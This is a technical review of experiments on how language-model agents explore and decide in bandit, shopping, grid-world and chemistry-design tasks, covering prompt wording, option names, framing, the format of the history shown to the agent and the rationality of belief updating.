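These are the main results for GPT-4 at temperature 0, with ten runs per prompt. The last column gives the median reward, rescaled so that always pressing a worse button scores 0 on average and always pressing the best one scores 1.

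| Prompt or algorithm | Suffix failures | $K \cdot \text{MinFrac}$ | Median reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (buttons, neutral, full list, one answer, no reasoning) | 50% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Basic + hint | 70% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Basic + summary | 60% | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Basic + chain of thought | 50% | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Basic + probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Hint + summary + chain of thought | 30% | 0.09 | 0.68 |
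| The same + probabilities | 0% | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Hint + summary + reinforced chain of thought | 0% | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 0.47 |

"Reinforced" means that the prompt includes the request for step-by-step reasoning twice, in the opening instructions and again after the history, because GPT-4 did not reliably reason when the request came only at the start. The reinforced prompt was the only GPT-4 prompt that avoided both failures, but it only narrowly beat the prompts that requested probabilities. A $K \cdot \text{MinFrac}$ of 0.33 means that the least-pressed button got about 7 presses out of 100, while 0.41 means about 8. The difference is easier to see over 200 rounds, where $K \cdot \text{MinFrac}$ did not fall for two prompts that requested probabilities, and their rewards dropped clearly below those of the algorithms.

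Krishnamurthy and colleagues count failures rather than rewards because rewards over 100 rounds can be misleading. The basic prompt earned more than UCB over that span, but luck typically moves a single run's score on this scale by about 0.25 in either direction, and half the runs happened to settle on the right button. When the researchers ran the basic prompt for 500 rounds, over 60% of the runs had suffix failures and the reward fell well behind UCB's.

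### Changing one thing at a time

The hint, the summary and the chain of thought each left the suffix failure rate unchanged or raised it when added alone to the basic prompt. Someone who tested one change at a time and kept only those that helped would therefore have ended with the original prompt. Adding up the separate effects predicts an 80% failure rate for all three together, but the actual rate was 30%, and 0% with the second request to reason. A plausible explanation is that the changes depend on one another. The summary shows which buttons the agent has neglected, the hint gives it a reason to try them, and the reasoning lets it use both when choosing.

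Ten runs per prompt are too few to establish this firmly. Five failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate from 19% to 81%, and seven in ten with 35% to 93%, so the table does not show that the hint alone did harm. The 80% prediction has a standard error of about 40 points. The contrast between five failures in ten and none in ten is stronger evidence, since a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if the two prompts were equally good. But the winning prompt was the best of several candidates, so its perfect score may partly reflect luck. A prompt with a true failure rate of 20% has an 11% chance of no failures in ten runs, and the chance that at least one of ten such prompts has none is 68%.

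Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore ran the winning prompt again, 40 times over 200 rounds, and its suffix failure rate was 3%. That result is much harder to attribute to chance. When they replaced the summary with the full list, the rate was 12%. The difference is only about five failed runs against one, and a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in five, though they treat it as fundamental. The version with the full list also had the higher median reward. GPT-4 was so expensive that they ran only ten configurations in the main test, and none of them combined exactly two of the three helpful changes.

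The winning prompt did not work well for other models. GPT-3.5, which reasoned without a second request, had suffix failures in 85% of 20 runs with the combination of hint, summary and chain of thought, compared with 50% with the basic prompt. Llama 2 failed in all ten runs with that combination. The scenario also mattered. When GPT-3.5 gave probabilities for buttons, its suffix failure rate ranged from 15% to 55% depending on the rest of the prompt. When it gave probabilities for advertisements, it made the greedy choice in every round and had a 70% suffix failure rate, whatever the rest of the prompt.

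A model can also follow a hint too closely. Loya, Sinha and Futrell (2023), in *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities*, used a game with two slot machines in which the player sees four past results and then makes either one choice or six. Changes to the prompt affected the results more than changes in temperature did. When the prompt told GPT-3.5 to reason and to go by each machine's average, and supplied the calculation, the model's regret fell below that of human players. When the prompt told it to pick the machine with fewer past results, which describes exploration but not when to stop, the model did significantly worse than random choice.

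There are only partial repeats of the 32-prompt test for newer models. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe a test by Park and colleagues, who gave the hard task to GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o with a prompt of their own. The prompt asked for reasoning and probabilities, and showed past results in a form that gave more weight to rarely chosen options. Both models succeeded. Without the weighting, GPT-4 spread its choices too evenly and GPT-4o had suffix failures. So asking for probabilities can work in a different prompt, even though it failed in every GPT-4 prompt in the table.

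### Names that carry meaning

Language models, unlike conventional bandit algorithms, receive the names of their options. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) measured how those names affect the models' choices. They adapted the winning prompt of 2024 for three newer models: Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each game had ten turns and three options, with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. In the main condition, each option always gave the same reward, so one try was enough to learn its value.

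Regret here is an agent's total loss divided by the largest possible loss. An agent that always takes the worst option loses 50 a turn, or 500 in total, and scores 1. One that tries each option once and then stays with the best loses 25 + 50 = 75 and scores 0.15, the same as UCB. An agent can score below 0.15 only through luck or prior knowledge.

Austin and colleagues used four sets of names. Random strings such as "f4tjo5" mean nothing. The other names were rank words ("Highest Reward"), adjectives with a good or bad ring ("excellent", "awful"), and names whose value the model could work out from general knowledge, such as garments that suit or don't suit the customer's weather. In the helpful version the attractive name belongs to the best option, and in the misleading version to the worst. The effects were largest when the model had to recommend clothes:

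| Names | Qwen3: helpful / misleading | OLMo: helpful / misleading | Gemini: helpful / misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank words | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| Garments | 0.04 / 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.91 | 0.07 / 0.56 |
| Good or bad adjectives | 0.10 / 0.34 | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Random strings | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

OLMo's score of 1.00 means that it recommended the worst item on every turn of all ten runs. The names were only part of its problem, though. With random strings it scored 0.47, close to the 0.5 average of an agent that picks one option at random and never switches. OLMo hardly explored, and the names determined which option it got stuck on. The effect of the names is clearer in Qwen3, which tried all three options in every run with random strings but only 1.2 or 1.3 on average with rank words.

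Gemini did best, and on a farming version of the task its score stayed between 0.15 and 0.17 whichever names the prompt used. Its better performance may be due to reasoning rather than to the model itself, since Austin and colleagues limited the other two models to 150 tokens of reasoning and set no limit for Gemini. The farming and clothing results also suggest that Gemini relied on names more when the task needed more general knowledge. With only ten runs per condition, small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between 0.01 and 0.90 is far too large to be due to chance.

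Is it a mistake to trust an option called "Highest Reward"? On the first turn, clearly not. After that it depends on how likely the names are to be wrong and how many turns remain. Suppose the agent has just received 25 from "Highest Reward", and the names are either right or exactly reversed. If they are right, trying "Lowest Reward" once costs 50. If they are reversed, switching gains 50 on each of the $n$ remaining turns. With probability $q$ that the names are reversed, the try is worthwhile when

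$$q \cdot 50n > (1-q) \cdot 50, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

An agent with nine turns left should stick with the names if it is more than 90% sure of them, but with 99 turns left it would have to be more than 99% sure. Relying on the names is therefore easier to justify in a ten-turn test than in a long deployment, though the agents in the test were not told how far apart the rewards were.

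Austin and colleagues had mixed results when they added a sentence warning that the names might mislead, which should raise $q$ above the threshold. With misleading garment names, the warning cut Gemini's regret from 0.56 to 0.18, but OLMo's stayed at about 0.91. Adding "Make sure to explore" to the warning lowered OLMo's regret to 0.41 but raised Gemini's to 0.25, apparently because Gemini kept exploring after it had seen all three options. When the names are helpful, both additions usually raise regret. For Qwen3 with helpful rank words, regret rose from 0.01 to 0.03 with the warning and to 0.17 with both. The prompt writer therefore has to know whether the names are reliable.

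Even the sign of the rewards affects how much a model explores. Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every reward, so that the averages became −25, −50 and −75. This doesn't change UCB's choices, because every option's score falls by the same amount. But OLMo's regret with misleading rank words fell from 1.00 to 0.38, because it tried other options more often. In a separate test, the researchers forced the model's first choice and varied the reward for it between −2 and 2. OLMo and Qwen3 were much more likely to switch when the reward was negative, but its exact size had no clear effect. In text about games and markets, a negative number usually means a bad result, so a model may infer from one that a better option is available, which would be wrong in a task where every option loses money.

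### Emotional context

Agents that talk to people also receive text unrelated to their decisions, such as a customer's complaint. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an emotional passage changes later choices. The researchers had a model write a short scene that would evoke anger, anxiety, sadness or happiness without naming the emotion, and placed the scene in the conversation as the model's own statement. The model then played 100 rounds of the Iowa Gambling Task, the four-deck card game described earlier. In people, happiness speeds up the early shift towards the good decks, while sadness makes the shift more gradual.

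Before the game, the researchers checked whether the scenes conveyed the intended emotion by having each model rate its own scenes for pleasantness and intensity. Gemma 3 and Phi-4 Mini gave overlapping ratings to anger and sadness, so the researchers dropped those two models and kept four others with between 4 and 20 billion parameters. The ratings show that the text expresses an emotion the model can recognise, but not that anything like an emotion persists during the game.

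Averaged over models and agent types, the emotional scenes had no significant effect on how well the agents played. Anger did have some effects in particular combinations of model and agent type. Ho and colleagues recorded when each agent first chose the same deck three times in a row. Anger made this happen about 11 rounds earlier in a simple agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, but later in the same kind of agent built on GPT-oss-20b. The Qwen effect remains significant after correcting for the dozen combinations tested. But anger did not significantly change the score in rounds 21 to 40 in any combination.

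When GPT-oss-20b had chosen mostly bad decks in the first 20 rounds, it was also slower to leave them in the next 20 if it was "angry". The other models showed this effect weakly or not at all.

The lack of an average effect is limited evidence that the emotional scene has no influence. With 18 runs per condition, an effect must be nearly one standard deviation to have an 80% chance of reaching significance in any one combination, so the tests could easily miss moderate effects. The scene also appears only once, before the game, and the agent then gets up to 100 rounds of feedback about which choices are rewarded. A scene placed right before a single decision might have more influence.

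Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, had models choose between a safe and a risky investment after seeing images that had no bearing on the payoff. Pleasant images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points. The models' estimates of the probability that the risky investment was good hardly moved and stayed close to the correct values, so a user who checked only those estimates would have noticed nothing wrong.

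### The same figures in different words

In investment work, the irrelevant difference between prompts is often how an analyst describes a number. CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026) reports a test of nine OpenAI models on ten investment scenarios, with 900 prompts to each model. The prompts presented the same financial information either positively or negatively. In one scenario, according to EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026), the prompt described the same year as either 77% client retention or 23% churn. The effect of framing was strongest and most consistent for client retention and for drawdown, the fall in an investment's value from its peak.

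Adding a definition of framing bias to the prompt made little difference. Having a person rewrite the prompt to include both the positive and the negative description reduced the bias most. A second model that screened prompts and rewrote one-sided ones also helped in most cases, but less, and its results varied with the scenario and the reasoning level.

The two-sided rewrite works partly because it makes the two versions of a prompt nearly identical. Both mention retention and churn, so their scores should be similar. This consistency is valuable, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate. If the figure is a percentage with an obvious complement, the harness can do the rewrite without a person, by calculating that 77% retained means 23% lost and printing both every time.

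Newer models may need this less. Auburn University's *testing how ai makes investment related decisions* (2026) describes research in which newer versions were less affected by framing and by irrelevant numbers, such as a share price from a year ago, but much more averse to possible losses. The underlying study, by Keshavarz, Seagraves and Sirmans, tested 48 models for 11 known biases, according to LeCompte's *AIs Only Human?* (2026). These findings are compatible with the CFA Institute's, since a model can be less affected by framing than its predecessor and still give different scores for retention and churn. The CFA Institute used only OpenAI models, so its results may not hold for other developers' models.

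### Vague goals

The wording of the goal matters most when following it takes effort. In Wadi and Ma's simulated shop, mentioned earlier, the models chose between coffee products and had to request each product detail separately. The researchers varied the goal, which either asked clearly for the lowest price per weight or was vaguer, and the cost of each request. Nordqvist reports how often the agents chose the product with the lowest unit price, averaged over the models:

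| Goal | Requests free | $10 per request |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

The clear goal adds only 5 points when requests are free, but 54 when they are costly. A developer who tested the vague prompt in a shop where looking things up is free would conclude that the wording hardly matters, and would discover its effect only after deployment. Lookups by real agents take time and computing, though they cost far less than $10 each.

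The agents failed because they didn't request all the information they needed. Given the vague goal and the cost, they often left out the package weight or the cents part of the price. Because splitting dollars from cents is artificial, Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the price in a single field. The agents could still leave out the weight, and without it they couldn't calculate a unit price, however carefully they reasoned.

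Yet skipping a request is sometimes reasonable. If requesting the weight really costs the customer $10, and the better bag of coffee saves $2, a good shopper doesn't request it. The 29% is an error only if the customer cares enough about the unit price to justify the requests, which a vague goal doesn't specify. The clear goal does specify this, and agents given it mostly paid for the information. Designers can avoid this ambiguity by stating what a good result is and how much effort or money the agent may spend to reach it.

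### When is sensitivity to wording an error?

A standard model of rational choice helps to separate the cases. Let $x$ be everything in the prompt, $o$ a possible outcome, $P$ its probability and $U$ its value to the user. The best action is

$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a, x)\; U(o \mid x).$$

A change of wording should change the choice only if it gives evidence about what will happen, which changes $P$, or about what the user wants, which changes $U$. Garment names are evidence about which recommendation will succeed, so an agent should use them until the rewards contradict them. A clearer shopping goal changes $U$. Zheng's images give neither kind of evidence, and the experiment also recorded the models' probabilities, so it can rule out a change in belief as the explanation.

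A model may have some reason to react to how the retention figures are worded. The two numbers are equivalent, but an analyst who writes "23% churn" may be signalling a problem, and a reader who picks up the signal is using real information about the analyst. In the CFA Institute's tests, the researchers chose the wording, so it carried no such signal. In a firm where people choose it, the model's reaction may be partly sensible, but whoever writes the prompt can then steer the score without changing any facts.

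Context about a purchase often changes $U$. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) sets out a test in which a model chooses between a standard and a premium product, such as two jams, after reading that the purchase is for pleasure or for a practical purpose. In the simplest form of the theory, a buyer takes the premium jam if

$$\alpha_Q\,(q_1 - q_0) > \alpha_P\,(p_1 - p_0),$$

where $q$ is quality, $p$ is price, and the two $\alpha$s are the weights the buyer gives them. Suppose the premium jam costs $3 more and is 2 points better. With equal weights the standard jam wins, because 2 is less than 3. If the jam is a treat and quality counts double, the premium jam wins, because 4 is more than 3. The theory predicts this shift for people and for models. An agent that ignored the context would be more consistent and would serve the buyer worse. How large the shift should be is a different matter,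 and the word "treat" doesn't settle it.

Comparisons with people can make good judgement look like bias. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) measured how much various cues changed the choices of shopping agents and people. People's choices shifted by about 4 percentage points for the order of the products, 5 for ratings, 9 for price and 10 for nudges, while some of the agents' shifts exceeded 90 points. Llama 4 Maverick favoured the cheaper product by 93 points when the ratings were equal, and o4-mini favoured the better-rated one by 81. The paper calls these biases that exceed human susceptibility. But most customers would want an agent to choose the cheaper product nearly every time if the two had the same rating and seemed otherwise alike, and the people's 9-point shift looks more like inattention. The 81-point preference for higher ratings is harder to defend, because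 a small difference in rating may not be worth a large difference in price.

Position is easier to judge. In the mock shop of Allouah and colleagues, where products were placed at random, each model favoured different columns, which looks like habit. In a real shop, a product may be listed first because it is good, so its position could be weak evidence of quality. But agents using that evidence should mostly agree about which positions are best.

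*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) proposes a common unit for such effects, the price increase that a marketing cue can offset. In a simple choice model where a cue adds $\gamma$ to a product's score and each extra dollar subtracts $\beta$, the cue is worth $\gamma/\beta$ dollars. A badge that adds 0.5 is therefore worth $1 to an agent with $\beta = 0.5$ and $10 to one with $\beta = 0.05$. Because a high figure can mean either that the cue is powerful or that the agent gives little weight to price, the paper warns against ranking models by this number alone. Judging whether an agent is wrong to pay an extra dollar for a product with the badge also requires knowing whether such products are worth a dollar more. The paper's tests also found a strong preference for the first option, and experimenters have to remove this bias before measuring anything else.

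## How should past results be shown to the agent?

A language model learns of earlier rounds only through the prompt, so the harness determines which past results are available to the agent. The prompt can include a list of every past round, only the latest rounds, a count and an average for each option, or no history. Chat-style harnesses often include the whole conversation, with the model's replies.

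### One history in two forms

Suppose an agent has spent ten rounds pressing five coloured buttons. The raw history is a list:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | blue | green | blue | red | red | blue | yellow | blue | red | blue |
| Payout | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The summarised history, in the format of *DORA Explorer*, has one line per button:

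- Blue button: pressed 5 times, average reward 0.60
- Green button: pressed 1 time, average reward 0.00
- Red button: pressed 3 times, average reward 0.67
- Yellow button: pressed 1 time, average reward 0.00
- Purple button: pressed 0 times

With the list, the model has to do the counting itself and can easily overlook purple, which never appears there. The summary includes the counts and has a separate line for purple.

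For this task the summary loses nothing that matters. If button $a$ pays 1 with a fixed probability $p_a$, and the agent has pressed it $n_a$ times and received $s_a$ ones, then the probability of the whole history is proportional to

$$\prod_a p_a^{\,s_a}(1-p_a)^{\,n_a-s_a}.$$

The order of the rounds does not appear in the formula, so any two histories with the same counts and averages give the same evidence about the buttons. Statisticians call a summary like these counts and averages *sufficient*. A summary also reduces how much the agent has to read. If one round takes 10 tokens to list, an agent in a 1,000-round game reads about 5 million tokens of history in total, compared with about 75,000 if each prompt has a 75-token summary instead.

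The result depends on the payout probabilities staying fixed. If blue got worse after round 5, the order would matter. The summary also grows quickly in richer tasks. A contextual bandit with five options and 1,000 kinds of visitor needs a count and an average for each combination, or 10,000 numbers. In a Markov decision process with 100 states, 4 actions and unknown rules, the agent would need 40,000 counts to record how often each action led from each state to each other state. In a short run, nearly all of these would be zero and could be left out. Nobody knows how to write an exact short summary of a day of a coding agent's work.

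Summaries for such tasks therefore reorganise the history more than they compress it. *Failing to Explore* (2026) describes a task in which the agent searches a tree for the node with the highest reward. At regular intervals, the harness replaces the transcript with a hand-off note that lists every past query, the best node so far, and the unexplored nodes adjacent to explored ones. Agents scored better with these notes than with the growing transcript.

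### Lists, summaries and transcripts

For simple bandits, a summary of past results usually works better than the full list, and GPT-4's best prompt used a summary. Austin and colleagues found that the summary also did better overall with the newer Qwen3-32B in three-option games. When the options had meaningless names, the model tried an average of 2.2 options with the full list and all three with the summary. Its regret fell from 0.23 to 0.16, about the same as UCB's. Misleading names also hurt performance less with the summary, though regret was still 0.79 when the names were misleading rank words.

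A "summarised" history can still include every past result. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), 18 copies of GPT-4o chose between two roads for 40 rounds. Each driver's cost on a road was 210 plus 10 for every driver on it, so no driver gained by switching when nine used each road. One prompt was a transcript that included the agent's earlier replies. The other, called "summarised" in the paper, left out the replies but still listed the outcome of every round. On average, the quieter road had about 15% of the drivers when agents saw the transcript and about 40% when they saw the list. Agents with the transcript kept leaving the crowded road together and crowding the other one.

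Which past results the prompt showed also mattered. On a second network with a shortcut, the shortcut was always each driver's best choice. When the prompt showed everyone's choices and the agent's own payoffs, an average of 4.7 of the 18 agents took the shortcut with the transcript and 10.9 with the list. When it showed only the agent's own choices and how much it had lost by not taking the best road, the averages were 17.5 and 17.7. Taking the shortcut didn't benefit the group, though, because each driver pays 360 when everyone takes it, compared with 300 when it doesn't exist and traffic splits evenly.

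The format of a short history seems to matter less in newer models. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The agents saw the history as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. The largest difference in cooperation between formats was 6.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 1.0 for DeepSeek, 2.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 13.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last three differences were not significant. Changing the description of the agent's persona shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points. But ten rounds are easy to read in any format, so the result may not hold for long games.

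### Human-like biases in repeated choice

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, tested whether models use the history of past results. Two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, chose between options A and B for 100 rounds. After each choice they saw the payoffs of both options, so they did not need to explore. In the *chat* format, the history was the conversation so far. In the *list* format, every prompt repeated all the past results. The table shows how often each model, and a group of human participants, chose B (in per cent).

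| A pays | B pays | Better on average | Gemini: list / chat | GPT: list / chat | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, or −10 one time in ten | A | 74 / 85 | 90 / 82 | 71 |
| 0 | −1, or 10 one time in ten | B | 16 / 14 | 33 / 49 | 28 |
| 6 or 0 | 8 or 0, at the same times as A | B | 96 / 67 | 77 / 59 | 91 |
| 6 or 0 | 9 or 0, when A pays the opposite | B | 61 / 50 | 53 / 51 | 65 |

In the first two tasks, both people and models mostly chose as if the rare payout did not exist, which psychologists call *underweighting of rare events*. This is less of a mistake here than it looks, because in the first task B is worse by only 0.1 per round, and after 100 rounds its average is still above zero in about 45% of runs. The last task is a better test, because after 100 rounds B has the higher average in about 97% of runs. Yet three of the four set-ups chose B only about half the time.

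Choosing whichever option paid more in the previous round would produce this pattern, since B pays more in half the rounds of the last task and nine in ten of the first. Averaged over the tasks, 78 to 91% of the models' choices matched that rule, compared with 67% of people's. The models' bias was human-like on average, but it came from a different response to past results. After a loss of 10, the models avoided B for one round and then went back to it. People reacted least to a rare event three rounds after it, then more strongly again over the following rounds, perhaps because they were looking for a pattern.

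The list helped Gemini most, even though both formats contain the same results. It did not remove the bias towards the last round. Showing counts and averages instead might have removed it, because the model would no longer see which result came last.

These findings seem to contradict the early commitment described above, where models barely reacted to an unrewarded choice. The difference may be that in the planet game the models saw only the payout of the planet they chose, while here the last line of the history explicitly showed which option had just done better.

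### Feedback in grid worlds

An agent that sees the whole state of a Markov decision process can ignore the past, and showing it past results can even do harm, as Yang, Leitner and Burke (2025) found in *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making*. Their agents had to reach a green square on a grid within 100 steps. The researchers added one kind of information at a time to the prompt and ran each version 100 times. These are the success rates of Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent:

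| Prompt | 5×5 grid | 16×16 grid | 9×9 grid with a wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state only | 98 | 98 | 31 |
| + chain of thought | 98 | 94 | 36 |
| + results of past moves | 96 | 64 | 22 |
| + reward for each move | 93 | 63 | 18 |
| + total reward so far | 95 | 79 | 30 |
| + the model's summary of its own strategy | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Random moves | 44 | 11 | 6 |

Yang and colleagues think the extra text distracts the model from what matters. The rewards may also mislead the model, because MiniGrid, the software behind these grids, gives no reward until the agent reaches the goal. Until then, even a model that is doing well sees only zeros. Text the model had written itself did the most harm, which is relevant to the written reviews of past attempts discussed later.

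The decline was less regular in the other model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. On the small grid, it succeeded in 92% of runs with chain of thought, 0% when the prompt also included past moves, and 88% when the prompt included all the feedback. Spreading attention more thinly would not explain that recovery. Such a small model may be sensitive to the exact form of the prompt. Both models date from 2024, and the experiment did not test feedback on newer ones. In the study described next, removing the history from much stronger models had no clear effect on their scores.

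### Five models choosing experiments

A chemist who has 1,728 possible recipes and can run only 50 experiments faces a hard exploration problem. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on problems of this kind. The problems used seven datasets of measured results on proteins, peptides, chemical reactions, catalysts and solar-cell molecules, so the harness could look up each outcome instead of running an experiment. In each of ten cycles, the model read a table of past candidates and their results, then proposed 3 to 10 new candidates.

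The prompt gave one of three levels of background information:

- *Default*: the real names of the ingredients and their chemical properties.
- *Alias*: the properties, but with labels such as "ligand_1" in place of most names.
- *Blind*: an abstract puzzle with no chemistry, whose options had names such as "birch" and "Lamborghini".

Each language model also ran in three versions: without reasoning, with reasoning, and as an agent that could call a statistical tool. The tool used the same methods the language models were compared against. These methods fit a statistical model that predicts a result $\mu$ with an uncertainty $\sigma$ for every candidate, then apply a selection rule. One rule, a relative of UCB, picks the candidates with the highest $\mu + 2\sigma$.

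No configuration decisively beat the average statistical method across the seven datasets. With default prompts, the models beat the best statistical method on the solar-cell molecules and one set of peptides but did worse elsewhere. Compared with the blind prompt, background information gave about the same benefit as one extra batch of experiments, with an interval from −0.2 to 2.6 batches. Adding the tool did not reliably raise the scores.

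Background knowledge could also hurt. In one reaction, the best ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst) was the obscure CgMe-PPh. GPT-5.4 used it in 48.5% of its proposals with the blind prompt but only 5.6% with the default prompt. With the default prompt, 63% of its proposals used X-Phos, which is far more common in the literature.

The models' proposals clustered around candidates already in the prompt. Akke and colleagues call this *context-stickiness*. They counted how many ingredients separated each proposal from the nearest past candidate. The reasoning models stayed closer to their history than any statistical method except one that only ever changes a single ingredient of the best candidate so far. They also fitted a choice model in which the probability of proposing candidate $x$ is

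$$P(x) \propto e^{V\mu(x) + U\sigma(x)},$$

with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. With default prompts $U$ was about −3. Of two candidates with equal predicted results, the one with an uncertainty one standard deviation higher had only about 5% of the other's odds of being proposed. A sentence telling the models to consider the whole search space and reduce uncertainty barely changed this, although 92% of the reasoning texts already mentioned exploring.

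The researchers then deleted the table of past results from the tool-using agent's prompt and switched off the filters that let the agent exclude candidates by hand. The tool still learned from all the data, so the agent could use the evidence without seeing it. With both changes, the agent explored about as much as Thompson sampling on the uncertainty measure. A further test on GPT-5.4 and Claude showed that removing the table accounted for most of the change.

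This is good evidence that the visible history causes the clustering, but the size of the recovery depends on the measure. With default prompts, those two models' proposals were about 0.3 closer to past candidates than random picks were, on a scale from 0 to 1, and removing the table reduced that gap by only about 0.05. Without the table, an agent has little to guide it except the tool's ranking, so some of the new exploration comes from the tool. The scores did not clearly change. Akke and colleagues suspect that staying close to past candidates helps on datasets where local search works well and hurts on others, but seven datasets were too few to confirm it.

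Context-stickiness may explain why models did about as well in earlier experiments when the results were shuffled among past candidates. Shuffling leaves the same candidates in the prompt, so a model that clusters around them may search much the same region either way. The earlier researchers had concluded that models ignore experimental feedback.

### Two tests of belief updating

An agent that clusters around past candidates could be ignoring the new results or giving them too much weight. To find out which, Akke and colleagues measured how the models' beliefs changed. They used a second model, GPT-5-mini, to estimate from each reasoning text the probability the agent gave to each ingredient being in the best candidate.

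Both of their tests use a basic property of rational belief. Suppose an agent gives a ligand a 40% chance of being the best. If it is the best, the next experiment succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.4. The overall chance of success is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. By Bayes' rule, the agent's belief will rise to 0.6 after a success and fall to 0.1 after a failure. Its average next belief is

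$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.4,$$

exactly what it believes now. A rise is more likely than a fall, but the fall would be larger. If the agent expected its belief to go up on average, it would already have a reason to believe more, and should raise its belief at once. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*.

The *Martingale score*, from He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tests this directly. It is the slope $M$ in a regression of each change in belief on the belief before it:

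$$\Delta b_t = M\,b_t + \text{constant} + \text{error}.$$

$M$ is zero for a rational agent. If $M$ is positive, strong beliefs tend to get stronger whatever the evidence, which is called *entrenchment*. If $M$ is negative, high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, as happens when an agent overreacts to one result and later corrects itself.

*Excess movement*, a measure from *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021), is how much an agent's belief moves minus how much its uncertainty falls. For a belief $b$ in a yes-or-no question, movement is the sum of the squared changes in $b$, and uncertainty is $b(1-b)$. A rational agent's excess movement is always zero on average. In the example, the expected movement is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, and uncertainty also falls by 0.06, from 0.24 to an average of 0.18. An agent whose belief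 goes from 0.5 to 0.9, back to 0.5 and up to 0.9 again has moved 0.48 but reduced its uncertainty by only 0.16. A rational agent may do this once by bad luck, but an agent whose excess movement is positive on average over many runs is overreacting.

Measurement noise can make a rational agent fail both tests. If the judge reads a belief as too high in one cycle, the next reading will probably be lower, and it will look as if the belief had fallen. With noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, a rational agent's measured slope tends towards

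$$-\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\beta)+\sigma_\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\beta$ is the true belief. If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the noise one of 0.05, the slope is about −0.06. The same noise also adds $2\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ to the movement measured at each step.

Akke and colleagues correct the slope by bringing in the belief from one cycle earlier, whose noise has nothing to do with the noise in the latest change:

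$$\tilde M = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta b_t,\, b_{t-1})}{\mathrm{Cov}(b_t,\, b_{t-1})}.$$

The correction for movement estimates the noise from how strongly each change reverses the one before, then subtracts it. This also removes some genuine overreaction, so the correction is cautious. For a simulated rational agent with noisy readings, the slope was −0.035 before the correction and 0.002 after.

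After correction, all five models still overreacted at all three levels of background information. Their beliefs moved about three times as much after the first batch as in later cycles. A few lucky or unlucky early results can therefore decide where the agent spends much of its budget. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) similarly reports that agents choosing which other agent to give a task to often settled on one early. Qwen2.5-7B in particular overreacted to noisy first outcomes and did not recover.

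The judge is a weak point because its probabilities were overconfident, which would also exaggerate how much the agent's beliefs changed. Akke and colleagues got the same result using beliefs inferred from the proposals alone. This helps, but an agent that deliberately tests different ingredients in each batch would also appear to change its beliefs a lot. The averages can also hide exceptions, such as GPT-5.4's persistence with X-Phos, which looks more like entrenchment.

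He et al. found the opposite, with positive slopes in 51 of 54 chain-of-thought set-ups. They did not correct for noise, but noise lowers the slope, so it cannot have produced their result. The difference is probably due to the task, since their models reasoned about forecasts, opinions and paper reviews without new evidence between steps, while the experiment-choosing models received new data in every cycle. A model may become more committed to a view as it reasons without new evidence, and still be too easily swayed by a new result.

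### When does more history help?

More information can't hurt an ideal reasoner, which can ignore whatever is irrelevant. Real agents also need the history when part of the state is hidden.

If conditions change, showing the agent an average of only recent results can work better than showing the full average or no history. Suppose a button's success rate dropped by 0.3 20 presses ago. An average over the last 100 presses is still about 0.24 too high, because 80 of them came before the drop. An average over the last 10 reflects only the new rate, but for a rate near 0.5 it has a standard error of 0.16, compared with 0.05 for 100 presses. The right number of presses to include depends on how fast conditions change, and the designer may have better information about that than the model does.

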